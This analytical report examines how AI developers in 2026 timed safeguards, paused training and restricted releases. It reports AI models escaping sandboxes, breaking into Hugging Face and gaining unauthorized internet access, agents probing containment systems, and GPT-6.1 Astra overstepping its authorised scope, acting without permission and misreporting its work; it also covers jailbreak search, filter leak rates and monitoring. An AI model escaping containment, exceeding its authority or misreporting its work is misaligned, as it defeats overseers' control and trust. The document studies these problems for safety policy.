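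Developers have replaced the compute count with several partial substitutes. Anthropic's 2024 policy treated six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining as a reason to test again, regardless of any change in compute. OpenAI reviews a model between stages, when its access widens, but these reviews can miss a tool or an upgrade added later.

Anthropic is also trying out a fixed wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability. A wait does not require a precise measurement of the jump, and it gives researchers at least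 some time to study the new model before the developer uses it to help build a successor.

### When work on a safeguard has to start

Testing on time is of limited use if the safeguards take another year to build. A developer can work out the latest safe starting date by subtraction:

latest start = expected date of the threshold − build time − allowance for forecast error

The allowance covers the possibility that the model reaches the threshold earlier than forecast. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that this happens more than three months early, a three-month allowance gives it a 90% chance of having the safeguards ready in time, provided that it builds them on schedule. A longer allowance makes a hold less likely but means spending money on safeguards before anyone needs them.

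Developers can have little time to build safeguards between one capability level and the next. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability, on 5 February 2026, and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 208 days later. To be ready by that date, any Critical safeguard that took longer than 208 days to build had to be started before GPT-5.3-Codex launched.

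Few build times for safeguards are public, but Anthropic's ASL-3 protections provide a lower bound. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its teams were already building them, and first applied them 219 days later, to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. If OpenAI's Critical safeguards had also taken 219 days, a team that started on the day of the first High launch would have finished 11 days late, even with a perfect forecast. With a 60-day allowance, the team would have had to start by 26 November 2025. Two weeks later, OpenAI was only just warning that its coming models would probably reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

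The comparison is rough because the two companies were building different things. OpenAI could extend monitoring that it already used on internal agents and large training runs, which presumably took less time than building it from nothing. But 1 September is a generous deadline, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and on 7 August the company could no longer rule out that level. Counting back from August instead moves the latest start to 1 November. The 208-day gap between the two levels is also uncertain and may have been shorter, because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution.

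The same dates are 208 days (6.8 months) apart, which is less than the 7.6 months that a 4-fold spacing between tests allows at normal growth. A developer that tested only at that spacing could have gone from High to Critical without a test in between.

OpenAI made some preparations. In December 2025, it announced a council of outside security experts to advise on its tests and safeguards. But it introduced some of the strictest controls only after the August finding. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not yet moved them into environments that met the new security standard. By the deadline rule, OpenAI started this work too late, and it delayed parts of Astra's development to compensate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the company's framework. The Hugging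 Face break-in also caused part of the delay.

A developer can avoid some of the forecasting by tying the deadline to an event. Anthropic once promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. If progress sped up, the deadline would come sooner. Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

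It is fair to object to sorting every risk into levels, but OpenAI already uses two for cyber risk, High and Critical. It could have promised to specify the Critical safeguards before launching any High model. The specification would then have been due on 5 February, 208 days before OpenAI published it. Specifying safeguards is only the first step, but engineers need the specification before they can build the right ones.

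### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes dates for much of its safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, lists goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Many of these goals need several departments to cooperate, and Anthropic hopes public deadlines will get people to prioritize this work. It shares an unredacted version of the roadmap with its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust.

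The table shows where the main goals stood after the update of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April and replaced by the next two goals |
| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly met |
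| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find ways around safeguards better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
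| Keep central records of all critical AI development and analyse them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen many parts of internal security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Propose ways to govern the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |

By Anthropic's own grading, this is a good record. Some of the early goals were easy because they asked only for a report or for projects to begin, but others were difficult. The clearest success is the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its safeguards should block. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks in its filters against biological weapons. It then gave an automated system the same eight questions and tested it on three generations of those filters. The system beat the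 best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. If the result holds up in the detailed account that Anthropic plans to publish, it will make shorter test intervals more practical.

In May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for the secure research environment by four and a half months so that the people involved could work on its broader security goal. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones soon, but it had done little on the matching physical security, which the goal had included. Anthropic promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it, and its explanation for the delay fits that promise. A fixed deadline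 might have kept engineers on the less useful project.

The alignment goal is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. It had also planned to study its models' behaviour systematically and to test its own alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it did much of this, but the tests with misaligned models were less extensive than it had intended. It also stopped running the data check routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic then retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. For now, the Roadmap has no dated alignment goal.

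That gap came at a bad time. According to the Roadmap, AI that could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research is plausible "as soon as early 2027", and Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by then. It retired the alignment goal on 19 October. On 10 November, as Zinner describes, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That was 52 days before the target date for central records of AI development, one of the measures Anthropic's policy lists for this threshold. The main security goal was not due until the following July.

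The declaration was based largely on models that Anthropic expected to build, so the safeguards may still be ready before those models are. But the forecast left no visible allowance for error. With a target date of 1 January and the threshold expected in early 2027, the safeguards will be ready in time only if the work finishes on schedule and the capability doesn't arrive early.

Because the goals are "not hard commitments", Anthropic only has to use its next Risk Report to disclose any it missed and explain any changes to the Roadmap. The capability forecast shapes the safety schedule, but a missed security deadline doesn't stop a training run.

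There is a reasonable case for goals of this kind. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could automate the search for jailbreaks or make its alignment assessments as thorough as it wanted. If every missed goal stopped development, the company would probably publish easier goals. Keeping the goals outside the main policy also makes sense because they change as the company learns from its projects. thezvi guessed that this was why Anthropic had put them in a separate document.

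Anthropic could make a few of the goals binding and leave the rest nonbinding. It might, for example, promise not to use any model for fully autonomous research until the central records were complete. The January deadline would then matter to the teams that wanted to use models this way as well as to the team building the records.

### Promises of computing power

A safety team also needs computing power, which the developer could usually use to train or run a more capable model instead. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the following four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly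 turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If the total had tripled each year, it would have been 27 times as large by mid-2026, and the pledged amount would have been about 0.7% of it. The pledge also set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could delay providing most of the computing power without clearly breaking the pledge.

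The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI put the compute used by its new monitoring at 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, including when it attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* pointed out that this is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If monitored inference uses 25 of every 100 units of the company's computing power, for example, monitoring adds 5 units, or 5% of the original total.

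The system saves compute by working in stages. Detectors that need little compute examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its actions with tools. The amount of compute needed varies considerably between workloads.

This is a better kind of promise than the one from 2023, even though it may involve less computing power, because the amount grows with the activity that creates the risk. A research team that wants to start another training run with tools must also set aside compute for monitoring, so a safety team doesn't need separate approval each time. But the promise covers only monitoring. Research into making models trustworthy still has to compete for the rest of the compute, and OpenAI gave no figure for that research,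 though it said it was investing "aggressively".

OpenAI did give safety research priority in one respect. Only some of its computing environments met the stricter security standard in August, and it chose to move safety and alignment work into them first. This let the safety teams get back to work before the teams building new capabilities. When teams are waiting for secure computing power, a rule like this can matter more than a promised percentage of compute.

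### Engineers moved to safety work

Anthropic has said more about staff than about compute. In August 2026, it disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, as Fortune (2026) reported. The timing fits the Roadmap, which shifted resources towards broad security improvements in early May. Anthropic began the move before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so at least the first transfers were not a reaction to that incident.

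In November, Anthropic announced staff transfers from different teams, along with a delay to its next training run. According to Mathur, it had already shifted dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, before it moved more than 100 employees, including some of its senior technical team leaders. Taking people from product work slows features that customers can see, and taking them from pretraining and reinforcement learning probably slows the next model, so the November transfers affect both.

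Adding staff speeds up some projects more than others. Anthropic reported that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and work like this is easy to divide among new staff. Alignment research is harder to speed up because a good engineer from another team may need months to learn the field. Someone who moved in late November would have had only a few weeks before pretraining was due to start in January, while the people who moved in April had time to make a larger difference.

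The numbers are also hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic did not say what share of its technical staff had moved or how long they would stay, and some could return to their old teams once the next model is in training. Outsiders could see such changes if Anthropic published the share of technical staff on safety work in every Risk Report. It already has to publish a report at least every six months, so this would take little extra effort.

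## Holds on training and on internal use

When safeguards are late, a developer can wait for them or go ahead without them. A hold on release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it doesn't reduce the risks that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally.

Some of those risks are greater before release. Developers know less about a model's alignment during training, so OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage. Testers also remove some of a model's safeguards to see what it could do without them. If the sandbox fails during such a test, the model has fewer safeguards than the version customers get.

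In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A condition on release could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during an internal test.

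Internal use can go wrong even when a model has passed its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one task for a long time, which gives it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

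OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, which means widening access in steps and learning from each one. That conclusion is reasonable, because the tests had missed these failures and staff found them by using the model. A total ban on internal use would have removed the risk, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from learning about it. A developer may therefore do better to limit who can use a model and what it can access.

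### OpenAI's holds from July to October

OpenAI's other holds in this period affected research and training. The table lists them in order, based on OpenAI's post of 18 August and later reports on the September stop.

| When | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Research without code or such tools | Clearance of each workload under new controls |
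| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | A move to a secured environment |
| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Not stated, but OpenAI did not mention pausing pretraining | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
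| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Additional safeguards |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped a broad class of work at once and then decided case by case what could restart. It soon let models run code again in a more limited way. Some workloads could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. This puts the burden on the team that wants to proceed, since its work stays paused until someone has checked it.

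OpenAI also required stronger isolation for any software that runs model-written code, and designed its network so that one compromised workload would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal systems. Astra and all other cyber-related work had to meet the strictest version of these rules, although OpenAI noted that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The hold on the largest run had the most demanding condition. Before scaling up, OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs and check that its safeguards worked. This order is sensible, but a small run can give only indirect evidence about a larger one, and OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its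 protections.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The August holds did not solve the containment problem. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training gained unauthorized internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected the breach, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, in a separate case.

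OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reported. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported that the pause lasted 11 days, but this is the maximum because it counts from the day of the incident.

OpenAI said its new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The dates give a rough upper limit on the time lost. If the two-week pause in August and the September stop affected the same work, that work lost 25 of the 92 days from July to September, or 27%. The loss for OpenAI as a whole was probably lower, because each pause covered only some of its models and activities.

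### Training without the internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access, rather than simply go back to its old way of training. Models can still use browsers and other tools, but they work with stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls this an "offline world".

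The decision followed tests in which OpenAI's own AI agents looked for ways out of its training systems. OpenAI had already cut most of the systems' connections to the internet but had kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, Business Standard reported. OpenAI now wants the limits on a model's access to hold even when the model keeps trying to get past them.

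This approach replaces a hold on training with a limit on how OpenAI trains. The company can keep training without giving a model access to the open internet before it knows how that model behaves. However, a model that learns only from stored pages may be worse at using live ones. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget pointed out that the company has not described what those safeguards would look like.

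Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet completely would be practical, arguing that research teams would more or less have to move into them. He also questioned whether the safety gain was worth the burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom. OpenAI's stored copy of the web avoids part of that burden. An OpenAI security engineer had said in September that another difficulty is that thousands of researchers build and change training environments, which depend on many different tools.

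### Safety cases for continuing to train

On 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries.

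It is harder to argue that training is safe than that deployment is, because the finished model isn't available to inspect when training begins, and the model changes as training goes on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI accepts the idea but calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

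The guidelines deal with this uncertainty by requiring evidence about three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training:** The developer checks its data and tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested, since a model that does may behave well only during tests.
- **Containment:** Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and the systems around it so that engineers can close the gaps. Records of what the agents did go into storage that nobody can edit.
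- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour and alerts a person on call.

Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders of a training run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

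The head of safety's veto is probably the most important part of these guidelines. The head of safety could stop a run even if everyone else wanted to continue, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Approval can also lapse. If staff discover something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they are supposed to start pausing every affected run immediately.

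OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a run quickly. Under the August rules, its monitoring system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for an hour after the problem was detected, and someone still had to decide to stop it. The September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody answers a priority alert in time.

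By November, OpenAI had a system that automatically stopped work if it detected that a model had reached the internet. It could also halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start with the order, so a quick halt helps only if monitoring detects the problem promptly.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the later steps depend on the safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November. One takes place before internal deployment and another before release. Each review considers the model together with its safeguards, because the same model may be safe enough in a sandbox but too dangerous with access to employees' computers. However, OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a model could advance without the group examining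 it.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that fully implementing the September guidelines would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, though he was unsure that would be enough. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still introducing them internally and expected them to change.

### Anthropic's pauses and its pretraining delay

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer and halted external cyber evaluations. An environment is a set of tasks, with the tools to attempt them, in which a model practises and earns rewards. Because Anthropic paused only the riskier environments, it could continue other training.

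About two weeks before OpenAI announced its new policy, Anthropic also began to restrict its newer models' access to the open internet, InfoCom reported.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and did not cite an incident as the reason. Amodei said the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's largest holds, by contrast, followed a break-in, an escape or a finding about a model's hacking ability.

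The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October described a delay of "more than a month" to better protect the weights against theft, as Tech Trenches noted. Amodei's November essay gave alignment as another reason for the delay. This reason is less obvious than security because much alignment training happens after pretraining, but researchers may learn something during the delay that changes how they want to train the model.

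Anthropic has not published criteria for extending the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether a start in January means that the safeguards are ready or that the company has decided to stop waiting.

### The 14-day wait and its effect on the pace

Anthropic's trial rule applies after training instead of before it. The company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

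The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, eventually without human involvement. Amodei does not think AI can do this alone yet, but warns that it "may be capable of it in the near future". If each model helps build the next one faster, a required delay between finishing a model and using it for this work slows the cycle.

It is possible to calculate the most that a wait could slow progress. Suppose a developer normally takes c days to get from one frontier model to the next, and that a wait of w days stops all progress towards the next model. Each cycle then takes c + w days, and the pace falls by:

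reduction = w ÷ (c + w)

Adding a 14-day wait to a 120-day cycle would lower the pace by about 10% (14 ÷ 134). The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lower it by 33% to 43%.

The real effect is smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model to work on the next one. If the new model would make them s times as fast, then during a wait of w days they do work that would take w ÷ s days with the new model, so they lose only w × (1 − 1/s) days. The table compares the upper bound with two invented cases, all for a 120-day cycle.

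| Wait | Upper bound: all progress stops | New model doubles research speed | New model adds 20% to research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 11% |

Even these lower figures may be too high. While they wait, developers can do work that doesn't need the newest model, such as preparing data or installing chips. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research falls under the exemption. Anthropic presumably also has to judge whether a new model advances the frontier.

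By the same calculation, a wait would matter more if new models came to do most of the research, because s would then be large and the slowdown would approach the upper bound. A shorter cycle would also increase the slowdown. With 60 days between models, the upper bound for a 14-day wait rises from 10% to 19%. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and a larger effect as self-improvement speeds up.

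A 14-day wait would still be a weak limit on a runaway process. If a developer needed no time to build each new model, that wait would allow 26 generations a year, compared with four for a 90-day wait.

### Objections to short and partial holds

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay may now hold back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

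This shows that the delay could be expensive for Anthropic, but not that it is long enough for the safety work. Anthropic's main goal for strengthening internal security is due in July 2027, about six months after pretraining could begin. Six weeks may be enough for the most urgent improvements, but Anthropic has not identified which must be finished first.

The financial cost is also uncertain. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic continued to release products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, while the delay affected a training run that customers could not see. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise does not prove that investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

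Another objection is that research continues on a smaller scale during a hold. OpenAI ran smaller training runs while its largest one was on hold, and Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods before pretraining starts. If they find a better algorithm in December, the January run may produce a stronger model than the November run would have. The hold would then delay progress by less than it delayed the model.

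This would be difficult to avoid without also stopping useful safety work. OpenAI wanted its smaller runs partly to test whether its safeguards worked, and the September stop interrupted testing along with training. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, which gives him a reason to exempt safety research from the 14-day rule. He wants developers to "slow down enough" to get through the most dangerous period safely, and he does not claim to be stopping progress.

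If Anthropic delays one training run by six weeks and then returns to its usual pace, its later models also arrive about six weeks late, but the gaps between them don't grow. A 14-day wait after every frontier model can add a new delay each time. If each wait delays the next model by the full 14 days, which is the upper bound, three waits add up to six weeks. Because these delays can accumulate, Anthropic has a good reason to keep the rule after the trial, even though the six-week delay attracted more attention.

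Competition is the hardest problem. A developer that holds back may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and may barely delay the arrival of dangerous models. PYMNTS drew the contrast between developers in an August headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its September stop hurt its competitive position and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

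Amodei agrees that a complete stop by companies like his would be a mistake. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

For smaller sacrifices, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one developer adopts a safer practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff, customers and public approval. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims that after hearing this from a few candidates, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

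OpenAI had good reasons to restrict internet access during training even without Anthropic's example. It announced its restriction about two weeks after Anthropic began its own, but it had been restructuring its systems since July and had just had another escape. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that gives up six weeks of its lead may therefore set a better example for its rivals but lose some of its influence over them.

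## Delayed and restricted releases

A developer gives up less of its lead by releasing a model to some customers, or with some abilities blocked, than by withholding it from everyone. It can restrict who gets the model, restrict which functions work, or offer two versions of the model with different safeguards. Most restricted releases in 2026 combined at least two of these methods.

### Vetted users first

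Vetted organisations are less likely to misuse a model, and any misuse is easier to trace, because the developer knows who they are, has a contract with them and has been told why they want the model. The evidence for wider access should come largely from these first users. From their use, the developer can learn which harmful requests got through and whether the model misbehaved in ways the tests had missed. OpenAI planned its limited preview of GPT-5.6 in roughly this way, intending to keep testing the models and working closely with partners before making them more widely available.

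GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, has the strictest terms of any OpenAI model described here. OpenAI rated it Critical and released it on 5 November 2026 to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). According to CNA, OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. On the same day, it gave all of those customers access to the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rates High. This order is sensible because a few defenders already have the stronger tool when more people get the weaker one. But the planned expansion of access to GPT-6 Cyber follows a schedule and doesn't depend on what OpenAI learns from the first customers.

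The rollout of GPT-6 Astra was faster still. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access on 3 September and that ChatGPT's paying subscribers would follow within days. One day later, the model was reaching Business customers and people on the $100 and $200 monthly plans, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI can't have learned much from its first customers in a day, so the case for wide access must have rested on the tests it ran before launch.

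Google also restricted access at first to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, 9to5Google reported. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though the article is hostile to Anthropic and not a strong source. If Argon was one of the four, its restriction lasted a few weeks or a little longer.

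Vetting also fails if people who weren't approved gain access. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous. Freedom Bunker claims that a group on the chat platform Discord gained access to the model on the first day. If that is true, the restrictions could work only if the model's accounts were secure.

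### Blocking some functions

Developers can also release a model to everyone but block some of its capabilities. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited Astra at launch to defensive security tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits. Trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme were to get more advanced functions later.

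OpenAI would need two kinds of evidence to justify unblocking a function for more people: that those people are who they claim to be, and that the block still holds when everyone else tries to get around it.

Such blocks address misuse by customers. They do much less to prevent a model from overstepping its instructions on its own, so OpenAI also uses monitoring similar to its internal system whenever outside users run Astra with tools.

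Blocking hacking functions is difficult because attack and defence need much the same knowledge. In *AI #173*, thezvi made this point about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He argued that if the model will help with defensive work, people can use similar requests to get around the filters, so the developer must either stop blocking such requests or take away much of the model's ability to code. He is probably right about finding flaws, since a defender and an attacker start by asking the same question. His argument seems weaker for later steps, such as running an exploit against somebody else's live system, which have fewer innocent uses.

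Developers sometimes block a function for reasons other than a safety threshold. When Fable 5 downgraded or rejected some requests in June, Anthropic gave national security as one reason. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips, and that most coding and machine-learning work was unaffected. Protecting an American lead in chips may be a reasonable goal, but it differs from preventing a catastrophe, and customers see the same refusal in both cases.

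### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to The Next Web, it is a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, the version without those guardrails, posed too great a cyber risk for public release. The US government suspended both models later that month. Anthropic took the same approach on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

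The safety of this arrangement depends heavily on the filters. If people can easily get past them, Fable may present much the same danger that kept Mythos 5 from the public, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out. Justifying Fable's release therefore requires evidence that the filters withstand people who are trying hard to get past them.

Even a good filter has trouble with persistence. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request gets through with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

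chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of attempts the filter stops | Chance of a leak in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. This makes an attack more likely to succeed than the table indicates. But a developer that bans an account after three suspicious requests keeps n small, so how quickly it notices an attack may matter as much as the filter's success rate.

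The filters also have to improve as models become more capable, because a leak rate that was tolerable for one model may be far too high for a successor that can do more damage with each leak.

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in the autumn. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These classifiers are automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, and the pause is to last until Anthropic can improve them.

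This pause is separate from the six-week delay announced in the same essay, which applies to the start of pretraining, though Johnson reports it as a delay to a release. The pause on releases has no end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. It apparently covers only some models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That would explain how Anthropic could release Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay, though the pause may have begun after that launch.

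The condition is good in principle because it ties the release to the state of a particular safeguard. But Amodei set no score that the classifiers must reach, so Anthropic will decide for itself when they are good enough.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. The stated reason was the model's behaviour in alignment tests, not a newly crossed capability threshold.

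OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to complete difficult tasks with little human help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work.

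The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's remark that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A model trained to persist can treat a missing permission as another obstacle, so the improvement and the failure may well have had the same cause. OpenAI said it would investigate.

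Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far GPT-6.1 fell short, because Jain described the standard without giving a passing score. OpenAI had a suitable test, which it introduced when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The test draws on lessons from the Hugging Face break-in and measures whether a model exceeds its authority when given a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A score for GPT-6.1 on the same test would make the cancellation much easier to interpret.

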